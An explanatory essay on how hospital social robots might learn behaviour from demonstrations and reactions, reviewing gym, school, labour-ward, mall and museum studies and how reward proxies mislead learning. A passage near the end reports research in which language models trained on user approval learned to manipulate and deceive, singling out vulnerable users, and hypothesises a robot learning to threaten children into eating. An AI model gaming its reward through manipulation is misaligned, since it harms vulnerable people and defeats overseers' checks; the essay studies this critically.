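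Senft and colleagues had expected the student's workload to fall as the robot improved. She said that supervising it did become easier, but the numbers of suggestions she accepted, refused and replaced stayed roughly constant across the 25 children. The robot made suggestions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them. Near the end, she wrote that she still tended to block its suggestions "even when they are valid". *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human Robot Alignment*, a dissertation on how robots learn what people want, makes the general point that a robot may learn a person's wishes perfectly through a process the person finds demanding and confusing. A nurse would be teaching the robot on top of her job, whereas the student had no patients to look after.

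### A coach that did not know when to be quiet

Winkle and colleagues used the same method in their gym, over 11 weeks. Ten people joined and nine finished. The instructor taught the robot by supervising at least 13 sessions with each of those nine, or at least 117 in total. The robot's inputs included the runner's heart rate, speed, personality scores and progress through the programme. The robot then ran 28 sessions without intervention, two to four per person.

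The learned robot chose actions in similar proportions to the instructor. The instructor had identified two runners as needing different kinds of support. The learned robot treated them significantly differently (p < 0.01), while the rule-based robot used almost the same mix of actions for both.

However, the robot never learned when to act. Doing nothing was sometimes the right choice, but the software had no proper way to represent it, so the robot produced a suggestion every time it received new data, twice a second. The researchers had limited it to one suggestion every ten seconds to avoid flooding the instructor's tablet. For the unsupervised sessions, they raised the gap to 30 seconds, the same as for the rule-based robot.

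This failure would matter more in a hospital than in a gym. Behaving well around patients often means staying quiet or not entering the room, and a system that learns only from the actions people take will have few examples of either. In the gym, a hand-written rule solved the problem, or at least hid it.

### Suggestions on a labour ward

Gombolay and colleagues have the best evidence that a robot can learn from hospital staff. Seven resource nurses spent two and a half hours in total running a simulated labour ward, and made about 3,000 decisions. The researchers turned each decision into a set of comparisons. If the nurse gave a new patient to one colleague, then that assignment beat every other assignment she could have made at that moment. From these comparisons the software learned a function f(q, r), which is 1 if assignment q should come before assignment r and 0 if not. It recommends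 the assignment that wins most often, which is the q with the largest value of

Σ_r f(q, r)

This avoids the problem of the unknown objective. The software needed only the nurses' choices, so they never had to explain what they were trying to achieve.

Twenty-four other nurses and doctors then ran the simulated ward with advice from either a Nao robot or a computer, and accepted or rejected each suggestion. When the advice was meant to be good, they accepted 188 of 208 suggestions (90.4%) from the robot and 176 of 203 (86.7%) from the computer. The difference was not statistically significant, so the high acceptance rates were due to the learned advice rather than the robot's body.

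The researchers had also made the software give deliberately bad advice, partly by recommending the assignment that won the fewest comparisons. Participants accepted 26 of the robot's 204 bad suggestions (about 13%), even though some of the bad advice was plainly impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Acceptance is therefore an imperfect measure of whether advice is good. The researchers acknowledge this and also had obstetric staff review the learned policy.

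In a three-hour trial with three users on a real labour ward, the robot handled seven of ten questions. It failed on the other three because of background noise.

The studies in the school, the gym and the simulated ward support learning from demonstrations much more than learning from patients' reactions. In all three, the researchers picked people to teach or demonstrate. These teachers chose actions, and in the school and the gym they also approved or refused the robot's suggestions. A child's last move or a runner's heart rate described the situation, but only the teacher supplied the label. Winkle and colleagues initially included two facial movements among their inputs, but tracking failed as people ran faster, probably because the treadmill shook the camera, so they removed both.

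Even the evidence for learning from demonstrations is incomplete. The labour-ward software learned to allocate nurses and beds, which is expert work but has little to do with manners. Robots learned social behaviour in a school and a gym, and nobody has shown that the same methods would work at a bedside. There, a robot that copies its teachers can also make small mistakes that lead it into situations none of them demonstrated.

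### Better than a script?

A hospital that can buy a scripted robot has no reason to train a robot instead unless the trained robot would be better for patients. Of the studies above, only Winkle's and Shiarlis's compared a trained robot with hand-written rules.

In the gym, some runners said that the learning robot's feedback became more accurate over time, or that it balanced encouraging and pushing them well. The researchers conclude that it behaved more appropriately than the rule-based robot, but they call the results preliminary. The comparison was uneven because the rule-based robot had fewer actions to choose from, so a runner who preferred the learning robot may just have liked its jokes. Part of its advantage could also have come from the instructor, since runners had spent many more sessions with the learning robot while he was choosing or checking its actions.

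Shiarlis and colleagues worked with a semi-autonomous telepresence robot, which lets a distant person move around a room and talk to the people in it. They report that their learned policy outperformed gradient boosting regression, a standard machine learning method, but say only that it "performs well against a hard-coded controller", meaning one written by hand. In *TERESA project adds a vital component to human robot interaction*, Whiteson describes repeated trials of a similar robot with dozens of elderly people at a French day centre, and calls it just a proof of concept.

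Senft and colleagues did not test a scripted robot, and they acknowledge that a hand-designed policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one.

Gombolay and colleagues compared learned advice with deliberately bad advice, which is easy to beat. One of their examples of a good suggestion, giving a new patient to a nurse who has none, would follow from a single written rule. The software presumably does better than simple rules when the ward is crowded and the choices are less obvious, but the experiment didn't test this.

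A fair trial would give both robots the same actions and the same amount of expert time, then measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as how many complete their rehabilitation. None of these studies did this. The fourth premise may well be true for jobs that depend on treating each person differently, like coaching, but so far there is little evidence for it.

### Robots that go on learning from each partner

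*Human Interactive Robot Learning* (2025) argues that enthusiasm for huge existing datasets has made it routine for humans to give demonstrations and for robots to then learn from them in isolation. It calls for people and robots to interact during the learning, as they did in the school and the gym.

Dey, Riener and Dosen go further in a Viewpoint in the journal *Science Robotics*. They want robots to learn with humans and with other robots, "not merely for them", and to carry what they learn over to partners they have not met. Their proposal has six parts:

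- built-in expectations about how interactions usually go
- a model of what each partner knows and wants
- skills that the robot can recombine
- adjustment to local norms
- a memory that keeps track of trust
- communication

They name clinics among the places where such robots could work.

In Nautilus' interview with Dey, *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), the interviewer illustrates the idea with Paro, a robotic seal used with dementia patients. Such a robot might learn that a 96-year-old woman gets anxious in the evenings, prefers jokes to reassurance, and accepts reminders only after a favourite song. Rules for this would be hard to write in advance because they would apply to only one person.

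This is attractive for care that lasts months or years. It suits an acute ward less well, since many patients go home within days, before a robot could learn much about their evenings. A robot could instead use what it had learned from earlier patients, but then it would be guessing about the new one.

Dey also says that data on physical interaction are tedious to collect, whereas developers of language models could take much of their text from the internet. She says that robots should begin with controlled experiences before entering the wider world, and that people must supervise what the robots learn and which data they use. Her proposal therefore still needs a teacher like the PhD student in Plymouth, and might need one for longer because the robots never stop learning.

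### Written rules and automated planning

Staff can check written rules in advance, but these rules leave out much of the variation between people, as well as any action for which nobody can state when a robot should take it.

A robot can combine written rules with learning. The "learned" coach in the gym was partly scripted, because the running programme determined when it told people to run or walk, and learning affected only the style of those instructions. The robot also learned which encouragement and comments to give between these instructions, subject to the 30-second gap. A hospital could similarly write rules for entering rooms and let the robot learn how to word a greeting.

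Automated planning requires less foresight from engineers than writing a script. They describe each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes, and software searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. To collect a pain score, for example, a robot must be within earshot of the patient, and the patient must be awake. If the door is closed, the planner can add a knock, and if a doctor is with the patient, it can schedule another errand first. No one has to write out each sequence, and a nurse can still inspect the plan.

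A planner can't account for conditions that the engineers left out of the robot's description of the world. If that description doesn't include bad news, the planner can't postpone a visit because a patient has just received some.

Pulido and colleagues used planning in a robot that led children through arm exercises and adapted the exercises to how each child was doing. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) write in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* that the robot relied heavily on experts to intervene.

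### Practising on simulated patients

Bettosi and colleagues tried a third alternative, training in simulation. Their humanoid robot, ARI, leads patients through 18 sets of shoulder exercises, and it has to learn how many repetitions to ask for in each set. Letting it experiment on patients would have been risky, so 33 people, nearly all physiotherapists or occupational therapists, acted as patients.

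A researcher controlled the robot while the clinicians performed the exercises, imitating a patient with a given range of motion and strength. In some sessions they acted as though the robot was asking for too much or too little. After each block of three sets, the robot asked how the exercises had felt. A language model turned the answer into an exertion score from 0 to 10, where 3 means moderate effort. Its scores were within one point of a physiotherapist's 94% of the time and identical 48% of the time.

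The researchers used 63 of these sessions to build a simulated patient, which could have any of three levels of tolerance and any of six patterns of performance, such as a struggling day or a slow decline. The robot's software then practised on it for 5,555 sessions. At the clinicians' average of 14 minutes a session, this would have taken about 1,300 hours with real people.

Before a final rescaling, the reward for each set was

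R = 0.8 × (repetitions done / repetitions the patient could manage)² + 0.2 × (1 − (E − 3)² / α)

E is the exertion score and α controls how steeply the reward falls as E moves away from 3. Suppose a simulated patient can manage 10 repetitions. If the robot asks for 9, the first term drops from 0.8 to about 0.65. If it asks for 11, the patient does 10 and the first term stays at 0.8. Only the exertion term discourages the robot from asking for too much, and the researchers call exertion scores highly subjective and unreliable as the only measure of difficulty.

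The trained policy adapted to simulated patients by setting higher targets for those with high tolerance and lowering targets when performance fell. But it had no information at the start of each session about what sort of day the patient was having, and on struggling days it set targets 0.27 to 1.10 repetitions too high on average, depending on the patient's tolerance.

Simulation spares patients the robot's early mistakes, but the robot learns about patients only what the designers put in. Here they used clinicians' impressions of patients, reduced to three types and six patterns. The researchers have not yet tested the policy on real patients, and they expect it to perform poorly when behaviour falls outside those patterns.

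The exertion score affects the reward during training, but the trained policy does not receive it as an input. The policy chooses the number of repetitions based on which set the patient is on, the patient's tolerance group and the repetitions completed in the last two sets. A patient who finished every repetition while saying that it hurt would therefore get the same instructions as one who felt fine.

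## What a reaction measures: comfort, compliance, engagement or benefit

A patient who finishes every exercise although it hurts is complying with the robot without being comfortable. Other favourable reactions are just as ambiguous, because they can indicate any of four things:

- comfort: the person feels at ease
- compliance: the person does what the robot asks
- engagement: the person keeps paying attention to the robot or talking to it
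- benefit: the person ends up better off, in health or in something else they have reason to care about, such as sleep or privacy

Hospitals buy robots to benefit patients. Comfort, compliance and engagement are measurable proxies for that benefit. They are often good proxies, and comfort can be a benefit in itself, for example if the robot Pepper makes a child less afraid of a needle. But training raises whichever measure the engineers chose, even for patients who become worse off as it rises.

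A six-year-old who is crying before a blood test may go quiet when a robot arrives, either because the child is absorbed in it or because the child is frightened of it. A microphone picks up the same silence in both cases. If training rewards silence, a robot that frightens children into silence will score as well as one that soothes them.

A patient with delirium, a sudden confusion that often follows surgery or an infection, might smile at the robot and chat with it for ten minutes because she thinks it is her grandson. She is comfortable and engaged, so a robot rewarded for smiles would get a high score for the conversation, even though a nurse would notice that she doesn't know where she is and call a doctor.

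Another patient is fasting before an operation, but nobody has updated the robot's task list, so it brings her a drink and she refuses it. Her refusal protects her, but a robot rewarded for accepted drinks would count it as a failure, and after enough failures it might learn to ask more persuasively.

### Three rewards in a shopping mall

An experiment in a Japanese shopping mall gives the best evidence of how the choice of proxy affects what a robot learns. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) reports how Song, Okafuji and colleagues, a different team from HUMAIN's, placed a 28-centimetre humanoid called Sota beside the mall's floor maps for 12 days. Sota gave directions and chatted, with answers composed by a language model. The learning affected only which of six speaking styles Sota used, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

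The team tested three rewards over more than 1,400 encounters in total, running two experimental conditions at a time, one on each of two floors. The first reward counted an encounter as a success if the shopper rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet. A 5 counted as a failure because people had rated robots generously in the team's earlier field studies. The second reward required the conversation to close with thanks or a goodbye. The third required at least two turns, so the shopper had to speak, get an answer and speak again. Three of the authors watched by camera and decided by majority vote whether encounters met the second and third criteria.

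None of the rewards recorded whether the shopper found the shop.

Sota chose its style by Thompson sampling, a method for picking among options while still finding out how good they are. The software keeps two numbers for each style, α and β, which usually start at 1. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, with an average of

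α / (α + β)

Before each encounter, the software draws a random success rate from each style's curve, and the robot uses the style with the highest draw. A style with few trials has a wide curve, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the robot to try it again. The robot rarely returns to a style that has mostly failed.

The team tried each style five times before the learning began. With closure as the reward, fast, detailed speech failed all five times. Since α and β both started at 1, this left α at 1 and β at 6, for an average estimated success rate of 14%. Normal, concise speech succeeded four times out of five, so its average estimate was 71%. A draw for the fast, detailed style would then beat a draw for the normal, concise one about once in 132 attempts. In the remaining 450 encounters, the robot used fast, detailed speech only three times and failed each time.

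| Speaking style | Rated 6 or 7 | Closed properly | Two or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 32 of 96 (33.3%) | 118 of 198 (59.6%) |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 (48.7%) | 0 of 9 (0%) | 2 of 8 (25.0%) |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 (63.3%) | 58 of 148 (39.2%) | 55 of 99 (55.6%) |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 (60.8%) | 38 of 105 (36.2%) | 9 of 18 (50.0%) |
| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 44 of 114 (38.6%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |
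| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 (55.8%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 70 of 117 (59.8%) |

Fast, detailed speech never succeeded when the reward was for ending the conversation properly, but it had the highest success rate when the reward was for a conversation of two or more turns. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers open up new topics, which keeps people talking and prevents a proper ending.

The 0% is less reliable than it looks, partly because it rests on only eight conversations. In another 450 encounters, Sota picked its style at random, and fast, detailed speech succeeded in 35 of 74 conversations (47.3%). If that were the true rate, eight failures in a row would happen about six times in a thousand, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. The shoppers were probably different, since most of the random encounters took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays.

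In the random encounters, the two fast styles ranked highest on all three measures. An engineer with only those results would conclude that Sota should talk fast whatever the reward. But the measures disagreed about some styles. Normal, concise speech came third for ratings and last for closure.

In total, the robot did slightly worse while learning than when it picked styles at random. While learning, it satisfied 57% of shoppers under the rating reward, closed 36% of conversations under the closure reward and reached two turns in 57% under the last reward. With random styles, the figures were 58%, 37% and 58%. The authors reasonably consider the comparison unfair because of the holidays, but that leaves the experiment without evidence that learning improved anything.

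The experiment shows that the same type of robot, using the same learning method, can form quite different habits under different rewards. Sota used normal, detailed speech in half of its encounters when ratings were the reward, and in 4% when turns were the reward. Early luck may explain part of the gap, but that would also be a concern in a hospital, where a robot might stop using a good way of speaking because its first five patients were tired.

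The measures also mean different things in a mall and on a ward. Shoppers approached Sota by choice and could walk off, so a second turn was some sign of interest. A patient in bed can't leave, and may keep answering out of politeness. People also say "Thank you, goodbye" to get rid of a visitor politely, so rewarding a robot for such closings could train it to be tiresome. Shoppers on their own gave lower ratings than people in groups, so a robot that visits single rooms might score worse than one in a waiting area even if it behaves just as well.

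### The museum guide that gave longer tours

*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) used engagement as the reward for Lindsey, a wheeled robot that guides visitors round the archaeology gallery of a museum in Lincoln, England. In an earlier analysis, visitors had completed only about 18% of its tours. Software used the robot's camera to score visitors' engagement about once a second, then averaged the scores over each of the robot's actions and classed the average as low, medium or high. The reward was a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from the bottom third of that range for low engagement, the middle third for medium and the top third for high.

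On its original tour, the robot Lindsey showed the exhibits in a set order and let visitors choose whether to hear more about each one. For eight weeks, the learning software chose both the order and whether visitors heard more. To encourage exploration, it gave a bonus to actions it had rarely tried, and it reduced the bonus as it gained experience.

Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the share of completed tours rose by about 30%. The researchers then brought back the fixed tour for two weeks, and both figures returned to roughly their old levels. This makes the museum study better evidence that learning changed how people behaved than the mall experiment is.

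However, the software detected less engagement during the learning weeks. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks, which visitors wore after the COVID-19 lockdowns, made engagement harder to detect. But detected engagement was higher again in the two weeks of fixed tours that followed, so masks can explain the drop only if visitors stopped wearing them around then.

The reward may partly explain this. Every action earned a reward above zero, and the software maximised the total over the tour, so each extra action raised the total. A low-engagement action earned 1/6 on average and a high-engagement action 5/6. A tour of two high-engagement actions therefore earned about 1.67, while a tour of twelve low-engagement actions earned 2. The researchers acknowledge that their reward favoured longer tours.

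Longer tours may have been good for the visitors, but the study didn't measure what they learned or whether they enjoyed themselves. A companion robot trained on a ward with the same reward could learn to stay at the bedside of a patient who needed to sleep.

### How much a face reveals

Software like Lindsey's depends on people's faces and postures to reveal something about their state of mind. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the common belief that each basic emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger. It relies partly on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional events on average, and in 15% to 25% for individual emotions.

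Suppose 40 of 100 children waiting for a blood test are frightened, and 19% of those 40 show the textbook fearful face. A robot that looks for that face will find about eight of them. If it treats the absence of a fearful face as comfort, it will wrongly class the other 32 as comfortable.

Smiles also occur without happiness. Psychologists have long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real joy. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. People also smile to show friendliness or submission, and a patient who depends on the staff has good reason to look friendly towards the staff's robot.

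Facial expressions do carry some information about emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* itself concludes that people smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance would predict. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differ between emotional experiences. A network trained on data like these might well do better than one that looks for six textbook expressions. But a pattern that holds across thousands of videos may not hold for a particular patient.

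Human observers partly get around this by using context. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people rated photographs of actors' faces with and without the scene being played, and their judgements changed with the scene. A nurse may know that a patient has just had bad news, but a robot usually has only the patient's face to interpret. Culture affects these judgements too. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in a face, which is a problem for a robot trained on patients in one country and used in another.

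The figures for expected expressions come from healthy adults, and illness can make faces harder to read. ALS, the disease that Alter-Ego's patients have, can weaken the facial muscles, and it makes some people laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad. People with advanced dementia may be unable to report pain, so nurses judge it from the patient's face, breathing, sounds and movements. A robot could also use some of those signals, but somebody would have to check its readings against a clinician's for that group of patients.

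Bodily measurements can be misread too. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a robot that sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. With some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and with others it stayed still. Oxytocin, a hormone popularly associated with bonding, rose when the expressive robot made its mistakes, and the people with the most oxytocin trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. If engineers took oxytocin as a sign of affection and rewarded a robot for raising it, the robot could learn to interrupt people.

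### People follow robots that are wrong

Compliance is easier to measure than comfort, since a camera can record whether someone followed the robot. But people sometimes follow a robot when they shouldn't. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led volunteers to a meeting room before a staged fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions out, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

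Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher. On the way to the meeting room, it led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove round in circles. After the alarm, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway everyone had come in through. People questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

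Later work has found much the same. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study of 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality, and people's exit choices and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical version.

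These people may not all have been foolish. A robot labelled as an emergency guide might have information about where the fire is, and most of the Georgia Tech volunteers were college students who may have assumed that somebody was supervising. The tendency also depends on the situation. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it into a secure student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups.

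The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that their robot had become an authority figure. A hospital robot could easily become one too, since it works among uniformed staff whose instructions patients are used to following.

This makes compliance a poor signal for correcting a learning robot's mistakes. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever someone follows it, and 95% of people follow it wherever it points. Pointing to the wrong exit then earns an average reward of 0.95, the same as pointing to the right one. Clinicians are harder to mislead, at least within their own field. In the labour-ward simulation, doctors and nurses rejected most of the deliberately bad suggestions. Most patients can't check a robot's advice as a clinician can, so they may behave more like the evacuees.

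### Distraction or explanation

In an invented example, a robot prepares children for a medical procedure by either distracting them with a game or explaining what is going to happen. Distraction calms 80% of the children, and explanation calms 60%. When a nurse later asks each child where it hurts and how much, 30% of the distracted children can report their pain clearly, compared with 70% of those who heard the explanation. The robot would learn to distract children if it were rewarded for calming them, but to explain the procedure if it were rewarded for clear pain reports.

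If the robot receives a reward of 1 when a child is calm, distraction averages 0.8 and explanation 0.6, so the robot learns to distract. If it receives the reward when a child clearly describes their pain, distraction averages 0.3 and explanation 0.7, so it learns to explain. For every 100 children, distracting rather than explaining leaves 20 more calm and 40 fewer able to describe their pain clearly.

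Whether a robot should aim to calm a patient or to get an accurate report of pain depends on the situation. During an injection that lasts seconds, calm may be all that matters. After an operation, the nurse needs the patient's report of pain to adjust the painkillers and may need it to notice a complication.

More data wouldn't correct the robot that was trained to treat calm as success. Data from a thousand children would only strengthen its estimate that distraction works better, and that estimate would be correct as a prediction of calm.

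### Persuading a child to eat

Some reactions result from persuasion. Robin, a child-sized robot from the Californian company Expper Technologies, talks and plays with patients in hospitals and dental clinics. Wessling (2026), in *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*, reports a story from the company's co-founder Davit Martirosyan about a child who had refused to eat for two days. Robin played with him for 15 or 20 minutes and then said it had to go. The child asked it to stay. Robin replied that it needed to charge its battery, and that the child needed to charge himself too, by eating.

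The article doesn't mention whether he ate. It reports Martirosyan's claim that Robin doesn't guide or push children to do things, which is hard to reconcile with his own story. It is also unclear whether software or one of Robin's human operators came up with the line.

Most parents would probably be grateful for it. Eating was in the child's interest, a child can understand the comparison with a battery, and he could still refuse. The objection is that Robin had first become good company and then mentioned food when he didn't want it to leave. If the robot's battery was full, it also lied to him.

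There is no agreed line between persuasion and manipulation, but three tests help distinguish them: whether what the robot tells the patient is true, whether the influence would still work if the patient understood how it worked, and whether the patient can refuse without losing something, such as the robot's company. A good outcome for the patient doesn't show that the robot passed any of these tests, because people can be manipulated for their own good.

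By these tests, the battery line is mild. Robin's usual routine looks worse on the first test, because the robot tells children about its own experience of the procedure they are about to have, such as having a tooth drilled, when it has had no such experience. An older child may take this as a game, but a four-year-old might not.

Learning makes it harder to control what a robot says to a child. A person who writes a line for the robot can consider whether it is fair to the child. Suppose the robot tries several lines and earns a reward whenever a child eats. A joke about its battery gets 30% of children to eat, and "I'll leave if you don't eat" gets 50%. A robot using Thompson sampling would gradually settle on the threat, although nobody had decided that it should threaten children. Rewarding smiles wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a child who has eaten to make the robot stay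 may well smile when it does.

Something similar has happened with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with the rest, so an average over all users would have looked fine. The users were simulated, and a chatbot has more freedom in what it says than a robot choosing among six styles of speech. But many social robots now use language models to talk. Hospitals have many patients who are confused, lonely or very young, and a robot trained on approval might learn to treat them differently from other patients.

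### Adding clinical outcomes to the reward

One reply is that engineers shouldn't train a hospital robot on a single reaction. They could combine several signals and include clinical outcomes, so that the robot gets little reward when a child is calm but can't report pain. Bettosi and colleagues did something similar in simulation, rewarding both completed repetitions and moderate exertion.

Combining rewards does help in the distraction example. If calm has weight w and a clear pain report has weight 1 − w, the average rewards are

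distraction: 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

explanation: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w)

With equal weights, explanation scores 0.65 and distraction 0.55. Distraction scores higher only if w is above two thirds, so the robot makes the better choice for post-operative children over a wide range of weights. But someone still has to choose the weight by judging how much a child's calm matters compared with the nurse's information, which the robot's data can't determine.

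Missing data can undo the improvement. A camera can score calm for every child within seconds, whereas a nurse on a busy ward may record a pain report for only one child in four. If the software counts a missing report as a failure, the share of clear reports falls to 7.5% for distraction and 17.5% for explanation. With the same equal weights, distraction now scores higher, by about 0.44 to 0.39, even though nothing about the children has changed. Better software would leave missing reports out of the average, but that solves the problem only if which children nurses ask is unrelated to how the children are doing, and nurses presumably ask the children who worry them most.

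Some outcomes are also too rare to learn from, while every child gives the robot a calm score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between outcome rates of 30% and 70% at the usual significance level, a study needs about 20 children per action. To detect that one action leads to a missed complication in 2% of children and another in 1%, it needs about 2,300 per action, which is more than the mall experiment's total for all six styles.

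Clinical outcomes also arrive late. Song and colleagues note that success in longer relationships may show only over time, and that learning from delayed or sparse rewards needs different methods from theirs. If a patient walks sooner after an operation, the cause may be the robot's encouragement, the physiotherapist's encouragement or a change in medication. A clinical measure can itself be a proxy. A robot rewarded for clear pain reports might coach children to give a confident number, even if it was inaccurate.

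Extra checks during training haven't reliably solved the problem for language models either. Williams and colleagues tried further safety training and used other models to filter out bad answers. Both approaches helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

A hospital could use outcomes and reactions for different purposes instead of adding them together. Clinicians would use outcomes to decide which actions the robot may take, and the robot would use reactions only to choose among those. In the distraction example, clinicians might require that at least 60% of children can report their pain afterwards. That rules out distraction on its own but allows explanation. It might also allow an explanation followed by a game, if that passed the same test, but the robot couldn't discover this option unless someone had added it to its list of actions.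 The robot could then learn from children's reactions whether to explain with a drawing or a puppet, a choice in which misreading a frown does little harm.

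## Whose reactions count: patients, visitors, staff and remote operators

A child can judge whether a puppet is more fun than a drawing, but not whether the explanation that comes with it is medically accurate. Everyone else a hospital robot might learn from is also unable to judge some of what it does.

Suppose a patient with an infectious illness waves a delivery robot into her room. If the software counts the wave as approval, the robot learns to enter isolation rooms. The patient knows better than anyone that she is lonely and would like company. A nurse in the corridor knows that the robot could carry the infection to the next room unless someone cleans it, but may not know how lonely the patient is. A remote operator knows that the robot's wheels tend to stick on the door sill, but may not know about the patient's loneliness or the infection risk.

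Whether someone is an expert depends on the judgement the robot is learning. A patient who is not an expert on infection control is still the best available expert on whether the robot frightens her. A visitor may know that his father is deaf in one ear but not that his father is fasting before an operation.

Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* describes a robotic bear that two kinds of operator ran together. Child life specialists, who help children cope with being in hospital, provided its voice, while engineers moved its limbs, head and eyes. A robot trained on those sessions would get its examples of speech from the specialists, who know children, and its examples of movement from the engineers, who know the robot.

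### The case against learning from non-experts

Experts who are new to part of the job make mistakes, just as non-experts do. For *Perspectives of Child Life Specialists*, Beran, Pearson and colleagues (2020) interviewed seven specialists who had worked for several years with a humanoid robot called MEDi at a children's hospital. The specialists went from fear to friendship as they learned to use it. Demonstrations recorded while they were still afraid would probably include hesitation that had nothing to do with the children.

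Collecting many demonstrations partly cancels out random mistakes, but not a bad habit that most of the staff share. Suppose a hospital requires its robot to stop for cleaning after every isolation room, and operators on a busy ward skip this 70% of the time. A robot trained on their demonstrations by behaviour cloning learns that skipping is the more likely action. If it always takes the most likely action, it will skip the cleaning every time and so do worse than the operators it learned from. More recordings from the same ward would reinforce this behaviour.

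Patients also differ in their reactions. In *The pilot study of group robot intervention on pediatric inpatients*, Tanaka, Makino and colleagues (2021) brought the robot dog aibo to 127 chronically ill children in a Japanese hospital. About two thirds of the children's expressions were positive, and about a quarter were negative or inappropriate. Reactions can also vary with age. In *Play-Based Activities with a CoderBot Robot on a Pediatric Ward*, parents and hospital caregivers reported that children aged six to ten stayed attentive throughout, while younger ones struggled. A four-year-old girl who was used to touch screens pressed the computer screen, got no response and waved the mouse about in annoyance. She was annoyed with the mouse more than with the robot.

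### A passing distance that nobody demonstrated

Disagreement causes trouble even when every demonstration is correct. In an invented example, 80% of the people in a corridor accept a robot that passes them at 0.5 metres, and the other 20% need 1.2 metres, perhaps because they are unsteady on their feet. Skilled operators give each person the distance that person needs. Engineers then train a policy with a single passing distance d, which minimises the squared error:

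0.8(d − 0.5)² + 0.2(d − 1.2)²

The minimum is at the average, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.64 metres. The robot passes the second group 56 centimetres too close, at a distance no operator used.

More data wouldn't change this. Minimising the absolute error instead gives the median, 0.5 metres, which ignores the unsteady people. A policy that reproduces the full spread of the demonstrations would use 1.2 metres one time in five, but at random, so an unsteady patient would usually still get 0.5. Engineers could also penalise closeness more heavily than distance. If the squared error counts four times as much when the robot is too close, the best single distance rises to 0.85 metres, which is still too close for unsteady people.

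The hospital could set 1.2 metres for everyone. That is probably right in a wide corridor, but in a narrow one the robot might spend much of the morning waiting.

The policy needs an input that separates the two groups to give each person the distance they need. Suppose half of those who need 1.2 metres use a walking frame, as do 5% of the others. Out of 100 people, 14 have frames, and ten of those need the extra space. If the frame is an input, the trained robot passes people with frames at 1.0 metre and everyone else at about 0.58. This helps the ten frame users who need extra space, but the ten people who need it and have no frame now get slightly less than the 0.64 metres they got before.

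Those ten may have poor sight, a recent hip operation or a fear of robots, none of which a camera is likely to detect. A nurse could ask patients on admission and record how far the robot should stay from each one. The robot would then have to recognise patients in the corridor, and someone would have to update the record as patients became steadier. This would leave the robot little to learn, since a written rule that looked up each patient's distance would work just as well.

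### Patients the robot rarely meets

The example assumes that the robot meets both groups in proportion to their numbers. But unsteady people spend more time in bed, so they might account for only 5 of every 100 recordings. The single distance then falls to about 0.54 metres. Engineers can bring it back to 0.64 by giving each of those five recordings nearly five times the weight of the others, but then five recordings represent a fifth of the patients. Reweighting cannot correct for a group that never appears in the data.

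Hospital studies often exclude groups for sensible reasons. *Preoperative anxiety management in children. Benefits of humanoid robots* describes an Italian experiment with patients aged 2 to 14 who were having minor surgery, such as a hernia repair. The researchers excluded other ages, major surgery and emergencies. A robot trained on recordings from such a study would have no examples of children on the way to emergency surgery, who may be especially frightened.

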